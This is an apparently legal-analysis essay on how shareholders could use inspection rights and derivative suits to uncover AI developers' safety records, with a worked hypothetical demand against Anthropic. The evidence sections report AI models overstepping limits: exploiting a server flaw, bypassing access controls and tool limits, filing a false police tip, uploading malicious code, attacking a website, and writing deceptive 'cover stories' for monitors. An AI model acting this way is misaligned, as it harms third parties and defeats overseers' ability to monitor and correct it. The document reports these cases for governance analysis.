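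Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares in the offering, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and trading began on November 19, 2026. Someone who first bought shares that day generally can't sue derivatively over anything the directors did or ignored before then. That earlier period includes Anthropic's growth from a start-up into one of the leading developers and the incidents it disclosed in its prospectus. Early investors and employees who already held stock can sue over that period, but they have strong financial and personal reasons not to. The departing safety researcher is a partial exception, since she may have held shares for years and no longer depends on the company for a salary.

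The rule matters less as time passes. If directors learned in September 2026 that a legally required safeguard did not work and were still ignoring the warning in January 2027, someone who bought shares in November could argue that the directors' failure to act in January was a new breach. The company would answer that it was a continuation of the earlier breach.

Inspection has no equivalent rule. An investor named Saito bought shares in the drug distributor McKesson in October 1998, three days after it agreed to merge with HBOC, a software company whose accounts turned out to be false. The Court of Chancery let him see only records created after his purchase. In 2002 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that limit, because earlier documents often show the causes of a later wrong. But it cautioned that a shareholder who wants to investigate events from long before their purchase may lack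 a proper purpose, especially if their only aim is to bring a derivative suit.

Someone who buys shares in November could therefore ask for Anthropic's board minutes from early 2026 if the minutes relate to a danger that still affects the company, such as a flaw in a model it continues to sell. A demand about a model the company withdrew in 2024 would look much more like curiosity about losses that other people suffered.

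### SpaceX's Texas terms

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so shareholders who want to investigate xAI have to use Texas law. Senate Bill 29, which Texas enacted in 2025, narrowed inspection rights, tightened pleading rules, and introduced presumptions in favour of directors and a minimum stake for derivative suits, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026).

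Even before Senate Bill 29, Texas required a shareholder to have held stock for six months, or to own 5% of it, before demanding records. People who bought in SpaceX's June offering will first qualify under the six-month rule in mid-December 2026. Under the bill, shareholders of listed companies generally have no right to inspect emails or text messages unless the message itself carried out a corporate action. The company may also refuse a demand if it reasonably determines that the demand is connected with a derivative suit the shareholder has brought or is expected to bring. Delaware's judges, by contrast, encourage shareholders to inspect records before bringing such a suit.

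SpaceX's bylaws add several more restrictions. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* sets out how they work:

- Disputes about how the company is run, including claims for breach of duty, go to the Texas Business Court.
- If that court decides a dispute does not belong there, it goes to fast-track arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce.
- Shareholders give up jury trials and class actions, though SpaceX may still combine claims against them.
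- Complaints must meet the PSLRA's pleading standards even in state court and arbitration, a requirement no court has tested.
- A shareholder needs about 3% of the stock to bring a derivative suit.

At the offering's valuation of about $1.77 trillion, a 3% stake was worth roughly $53 billion. (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* gives $37 billion because it uses an older valuation of $1.25 trillion.) An Anthropic shareholder would need only one share to bring the same kind of suit, if they had owned it early enough.

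Even a shareholder with that much stock would have a difficult claim. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* explains that Texas law shields officers and directors unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law, or acted beyond the company's powers. Those exceptions might cover directors who knew that xAI was breaking a safety statute and let it continue, but would be harder to apply to directors who, like Blue Bell's, never set up any way of hearing about safety.

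### Compulsory arbitration

Until recently, it was not practical for companies going public to require investors to arbitrate their claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission must declare a registration statement effective before a company can sell shares to the public, and for years companies expected it to refuse if their bylaws required arbitration. In September 2025, the Commission announced that such a clause would no longer affect its decision. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) identifies SpaceX as the first large company to use the new policy.

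This largely closes the third route to anyone seeking documents. Arbitration is private, with no public docket and no equivalent of Delaware's Rule 5.1. In a fast-track case under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, the arbitrator can limit or refuse requests for documents. If xAI's executives told investors that a model was safe while holding test results that showed the opposite, a shareholder might win compensation without the public learning about the tests.

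The arrangement may not last in its current form. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* were certain that someone would challenge it in court. They also warned that a ban on class actions could leave SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations, since many small investors with the same complaint could each file one.

Delaware companies might also try to force securities claims into arbitration. The legislature amended Section 115 in 2025 so that clauses covering claims other than internal ones must leave at least one Delaware court available. Many lawyers read this as a ban on compulsory arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Has No Ban on Public Companies Mandating Arbitration* argues that it is not, because the text never mentions arbitration. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Law Permits Companies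 to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026) adds that the section binds shareholders only "in their capacity as stockholders", whereas many people who bring securities claims have already sold their shares. The second argument would have the strange result that a company could force former shareholders into arbitration but not current ones. Simpson Thacher (2025) advised companies to consider whether state law would let them enforce such clauses.

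### Should shareholders be able to sign these rights away?

Companies were restricting lawsuits before SpaceX did. After the Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that investors could bring claims over a prospectus in state courts, many companies faced the same suit in two courts at once, according to The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026). They responded with clauses naming a single court for such suits. These clauses seem fair enough, since they leave investors a judge, discovery and a public record.

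SpaceX's terms can also be defended on the ground that Texas offers fixed rules, whereas Delaware's judges may strike down a lawful act because it was unfair. The Texas Lawbook traces this difference to the two states' legal traditions. Founders with long-term projects may value knowing in advance what they can be sued for. SpaceX also published its terms before it sold shares to the public, so investors who disliked them could have bought something else. Investors in technology companies have not obviously suffered from giving founders control. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

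In a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in May, pension officials from New York and California complained that Texas law adds "procedural hurdles" to shareholders' proposals and to campaigns against directors, and that SpaceX had barred holders of less than 3% of its stock from suing derivatively. Fortune calculated that probably only Musk would own enough stock to bring such a suit. Because he controls the company, he is also the most likely defendant.

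The officials have the stronger argument about the 3% rule. A threshold meant to screen out frivolous suits should still let a large pension fund with a serious complaint go to court, and this one probably doesn't. The reply that investors knew the terms is less convincing for index funds, which have to buy what the index contains. It doesn't apply to people outside the company, who never agreed to the terms but may learn about a hazard only because a shareholder sued. Ritter's figures measure returns to shareholders, so they can't show whether a company's directors are being told about dangers to everyone else.

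### Asking Anthropic's backers instead

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested or agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI. Shareholders of these four companies might hope to use their stock to learn about Anthropic or OpenAI, especially if they bought Anthropic's own stock too late to sue.

An investor's shareholders would be unlikely to get a developer's records by treating the developer as a subsidiary. Section 220 covers the records of an entity that the company owns wholly or partly, but only if the company also controls its affairs. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%, Rijo reports, and its Class N shares carry no general votes. Amazon could not order Anthropic to hand over a safety report, so Amazon's shareholders can't require it to get one. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, because a foundation, not Microsoft, chooses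 the directors. Alphabet, however, owns Google DeepMind outright, so an Alphabet shareholder with a proper purpose can seek board-level records about DeepMind's models, but would have no such claim to Anthropic's records.

An inspection demand may reach the backer's own board papers. If Amazon's directors approved an investment after reading an assessment of Anthropic's risks, the board received that assessment in connection with an action, and it is Amazon's record even if Anthropic supplied the contents. Amazon's directors have good reason to follow Anthropic closely. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

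The shareholder would still need a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing at Amazon, and backing a developer that later causes harm is normally a business risk rather than wrongdoing. The shareholder would have a better case if Amazon had told its investors that it had checked Anthropic's safeguards and there was evidence that it had not. A shareholder who only wants to value Amazon's shares would have to explain why the market price and published accounts are not enough.

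The shareholder would probably receive documents that deal more with money than with safety. The contracts that Anthropic filed publicly cover chips, interest rates and revenue targets, and many of the figures are blacked out. Amazon may also have promised to keep Anthropic's information confidential, and it would cite that promise when deciding what to redact. A short passage on safety in an investment paper could still be revealing, because it would show what an outside investor with billions of dollars at stake had asked and been told.

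Amazon and Google are shareholders of Anthropic, so they could send it their own Section 220 demands. They are unlikely to need to, since a company that supplies a developer's chips and much of its money can usually negotiate a contract that entitles it to information. They also have little reason to publish what they learn, because bad news about Anthropic would reduce the value of their stakes.

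### Developers that remain private

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement, but that a listing might take a while. Until it lists, only its foundation, investors and employees with stock can use Section 220. Start-ups often ask employees to waive inspection rights when they receive shares, so it is worth checking for such a clause before writing to the company. Because OpenAI is an unlisted public benefit corporation, the full 2% threshold applies, and only its largest holders could sue over the balancing duty.

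Federal law also forbids fraud in private share sales. But unless the shares trade in an efficient market, judges don't presume that investors relied on a misleading statement. Each person who bought OpenAI stock privately would have to prove that they had read the statement and acted on it, which makes a class action impractical. Large funds are the investors most able to bring such a claim alone, and they usually negotiate for information before they invest.

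## An inspection demand about AI safety, worked through

Section 220 mainly yields documents that went to the directors, so a shareholder of an AI developer first has to find out what the directors receive. The shareholder can learn much of this from the developer's own safety policies.

### What the directors receive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Every three to six months, staff write a risk report on what the company's models can do, how they behave and which safeguards are in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, approve the report and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. They then send the report, their decision and other employees' criticisms of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

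The directors therefore normally see a risk report after the executives have decided. But according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks other developers create.

The board also approves changes to the policy and gets a quarterly update on employees' reports of possible breaches. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the directors promptly. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also describes a board safety and risk committee. The trustees receive regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, and since April 2026 they have been able to request an outside review of a risk report, according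 to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy.

At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models. But the committee now belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Section 220 can cover a corporation's subsidiaries but not its parent, so OpenAI's shareholders might be unable to get the committee's minutes. Many directors sit on both boards, but the company could argue that they had read a safety paper only as foundation directors.

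Google and Meta told their boards less about safety, at least under the frameworks they published in 2025. Under Google DeepMind's framework, serious warnings went to internal councils of managers and researchers, while Meta's left decisions to senior managers. Neither framework provided for regular reports on dangerous capabilities to the parent company's directors. A shareholder would have to ask for whatever had reached the board's audit committee, which oversees risk at both companies.

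Raw test results, transcripts of a model's actions, messages in incident channels and memos opposing a release normally stay with staff. At Anthropic, directors usually receive an update about employees' breach reports, not the reports themselves. Dissent formally reaches the directors only through the internal criticism that accompanies each risk report.

### The fund and its evidence

Suppose a teachers' pension fund bought 30,000 Class A shares in Anthropic's offering for $2.49 million. In December 2026, the fund sends a sworn demand to the company's office at 548 Market Street in San Francisco. No court has ruled on a demand like this, so the outcomes described here are predictions.

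The fund relies first on Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. During tests and internal use, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. Fortune reported that in one July case, Claude had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

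Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported on July 30 and September 9. In those incidents, the company told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

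The fund also cites *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some feared executives would choose profits over safety. Finally, the fund cites Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic.

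### Whether the purpose is proper

Anthropic could argue that the fund is campaigning against fast AI development and that the pace of development is a business decision. The fund would reply that investigating wrongdoing is an accepted purpose and that it has a financial interest in finding out, because a company whose models break into other people's systems may face lawsuits and lose government customers.

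Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also helps, because the fund owns enough stock to sue over the balancing duty if the share price does not fall too far. Safety is therefore relevant to the fund's interest as a shareholder even apart from its effect on profits.

The fund would probably pass this test if its own officers decided to send the letter and kept policy demands out of it. A paragraph urging Anthropic to stop training new models would give the company its best objection.

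### Wrongdoing or only danger

The fund's greatest difficulty would be showing a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. The Axios article and the resignation are mostly evidence of danger. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release isn't accusing the company of breaking the law, especially if the company hasn't released it. A judge may rely on unnamed sources, but the ones in the article were discussing two companies, and it is often unclear which one they meant. The article also contains some evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

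The fund would do better to cite Anthropic's own publications. Federal law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and Claude apparently did things that could be crimes if a person did them on purpose. After the July incidents, the directors had reason to ask whether the same thing was happening in other tests and in daily use. If they didn't ask, or if new cases occurred while they waited, they may have ignored a red flag.

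Anthropic would blame the earlier incidents on the configuration error, and all of them occurred in tests built by one outside partner. But when Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The fund could argue that Anthropic therefore knew the model was a problem as well as the test.

Anthropic has a good reply, because the statute requires intent and nobody at the company seems to have wanted Claude to enter those systems. The company found the cases itself, published them and notified those affected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company may also have found the October cases only because it searched its records after July, which would make them evidence of a response.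 No regulator appears to have accused Anthropic of breaking the law in any of these cases. If a judge treated voluntary disclosure as grounds for suspicion, other developers would have a reason to disclose less.

The fund couldn't fill the gap by citing a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic notes that the policy is voluntary and that it addresses California's SB 53 in separate documents, so the fund would need to show a breach of those documents. The breach would also have to be more serious than the lapse Anthropic admitted in 2024, when it completed a set of evaluations three days late.

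On this evidence the fund would probably lose, with perhaps a three in five chance of defeat. Its chances would improve if it limited its demand to what the directors learned and did about unauthorised access between July 30 and October 9, and used the Axios article as background.

Evidence contradicting Anthropic's public statements would help even more. Axios's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for human monitors. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had found no evidence of its models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Both could be true, since a model can deceive its monitors to finish its assigned task. But if a former employee said that Anthropic already had evidence of a model hiding a goal of its own when the prospectus came out, the fund would have a credible basis to investigate whether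 the statement was misleading.

### Which papers the fund could get

Suppose the judge lets the fund inspect records, or Anthropic offers some to avoid a public trial soon after its listing. The fund should then get the minutes of board and safety committee meetings at which directors discussed the incidents, with other subjects blacked out.

The papers behind those discussions are harder to obtain because of the statute's "actions taken" limit. The Responsible Scaling Policy calls the step at which directors receive a finished risk report "governance notification". Anthropic could argue that directors take no action when they are notified of a report or receive the quarterly updates on possible breaches.

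The fund should therefore look for a decision connected with each paper. The best candidate is the share offering, because a majority of the directors had to sign the registration statement, which described the cybersecurity incidents. A briefing on those incidents was arguably connected with approving the statement, much as the presentations to Clovis's directors were connected with the annual report they signed.

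Changes to the policy are also board actions, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did, and the February version dropped that commitment. The papers explaining that change to the directors would be interesting, but they probably wouldn't be specifically related to a demand about computer intrusions. A shareholder who wanted them would need evidence that the directors acted improperly in making the change.

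An inspection demand probably would not cover the trustees' briefings. The trust is a shareholder of Anthropic, not a committee of its board, so its papers are not on the statutory list unless the directors also received them.

### Privilege and confidentiality

Anthropic's lawyers probably advised on whether the incidents broke any law, whom to notify and what the prospectus should disclose. The fund could invoke the Garner exception, since it is a genuine investor and could probably identify the advice by date. But its claim is weak and the minutes might already show what the directors did, so the advice would probably stay secret.

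The company would find it harder to withhold the technical investigation as privileged, because staff who search transcripts to find and fix failures are doing engineering work. Privilege probably doesn't cover what Anthropic told the White House. In both cases, the fund would still have to show that the documents were on the statutory list.

Anthropic has declined to name the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A judge would almost certainly let the company redact those names. The fund could reasonably object to permanent secrecy about the directors' conduct, since the incidents are already public. The two sides would probably agree to keep everything confidential for a fixed period, with exceptions for any lawsuit the fund brings.

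The fund should also ask for permission to show the records to the trustees, who can replace most of the board. If the trustees did nothing, the fund would have little power to make them act. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and throughout the litigation.

| Document | Would the fund get it? (predictions) |
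|---|---|
| Minutes of board and safety committee discussions of the incidents | Yes, with redactions |
| Briefings on the incidents before the directors approved the prospectus | Probably |
| Papers on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Only if the changes concerned this kind of incident |
| Unredacted risk reports and employees' criticisms of them | Probably not, unless the board had to approve the report |
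| Quarterly updates on possible breaches | Probably not, though the minutes may mention them |
| Briefings for the trustees | No, unless the board used them for a decision |
| Legal advice about the incidents | No |
| Raw test results, transcripts and incident-channel messages | No |
| Memos to managers opposing a release | No, unless they reached the directors before a decision |

### A missed incident report

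Now suppose California's Office of Emergency Services announces in January 2027 that Anthropic took forty days to report a critical safety incident, when SB 53 allows fifteen. The fund would very probably pass the credible-basis test, because it could point to a breach of a statute. If the board voted on how to respond, the related briefing would fall within the statutory list. The fund would also have a better chance of using the Garner exception, especially if it had evidence that lawyers had warned the company about the deadline.

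None of the incidents Anthropic has published clearly required such a report. The law's definition mostly covers events that cause deaths or injuries. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The cover stories that Axios's sources described might qualify if a model wrote them during ordinary work inside the company.

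### A serious accident

If a Claude agent shut down a hospital's network and several patients died, the fund would probably win inspection within months. The deaths would not by themselves prove wrongdoing, but investigators would soon produce evidence, and the fund could cite the October report as an earlier warning.

The fund might not receive many more documents, since the statutory list would still exclude ordinary emails and Anthropic's lawyers would probably direct the new investigation to keep it privileged. The fund's best source might be a regulator's findings, which it could use to describe a particular internal warning precisely enough to ask for it.

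### A board with no minutes on safety

The fund couldn't know in advance what the minutes left out, so it would face the same difficulty in showing a credible basis. If it won inspection, receiving very little could be the most useful result. Anthropic has promised in its policy to give the board quarterly updates on possible breaches, and its prospectus describes a committee that helps oversee safety. If neither appeared in the minutes, the fund could infer that the directors weren't doing what the company had told the public they did. That would give it a starting point for an information-systems claim, and possibly for a claim that the prospectus was misleading.

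If the committee had met without taking minutes, the fund could ask for substitute records. If minutes existed but didn't mention safety, the fund would probably have to settle for the inference that the committee hadn't discussed it.

### A Texas company

If Anthropic were a Texas corporation with SpaceX's bylaws, the December demand would fail because the fund would meet neither the six-month holding period nor the alternative 5% threshold. The fund could not send a demand until May 2027.

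The company could then try to refuse by arguing that it expected the fund to bring a derivative suit. That argument would be awkward if the company's bylaws require 3% of the stock to bring such a suit, because the company would be claiming to expect a suit its own rules forbid. It could reply that the fund might join with larger shareholders. Even if the fund's demand succeeded, the fund would probably learn no more than it would from a successful Delaware demand.

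### What Anthropic already publishes

Anthropic publishes a system card, an account of a model's tests and behaviour, with each release. It also publishes risk reports, a roadmap of its safety goals and accounts of incidents. In September it released the transcript of one of Claude's attacks so that others could analyse it. The company redacts some material from the public risk reports but promises to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

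The fund could learn far more about the models, such as whether Claude can break into a server, from these publications than from board minutes. The minutes might cover a committee's discussion of an incident in two paragraphs, while a system card can include test results, examples and the researchers' doubts about their own methods.

The inspected records might also show when the board first heard about the July incidents, whether anyone proposed suspending the tests and how long the discussion lasted. They could show whether the directors received a more alarming account than the public did.

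The full risk reports and employees' criticisms of them are the documents most likely to answer that last question. Anthropic promises to share the final, unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, but the fund would probably not get them because the directors usually receive them after the executives have decided. Its chances would be much better if Anthropic justified going ahead by citing the risks its competitors create, because the directors would then have to vote.
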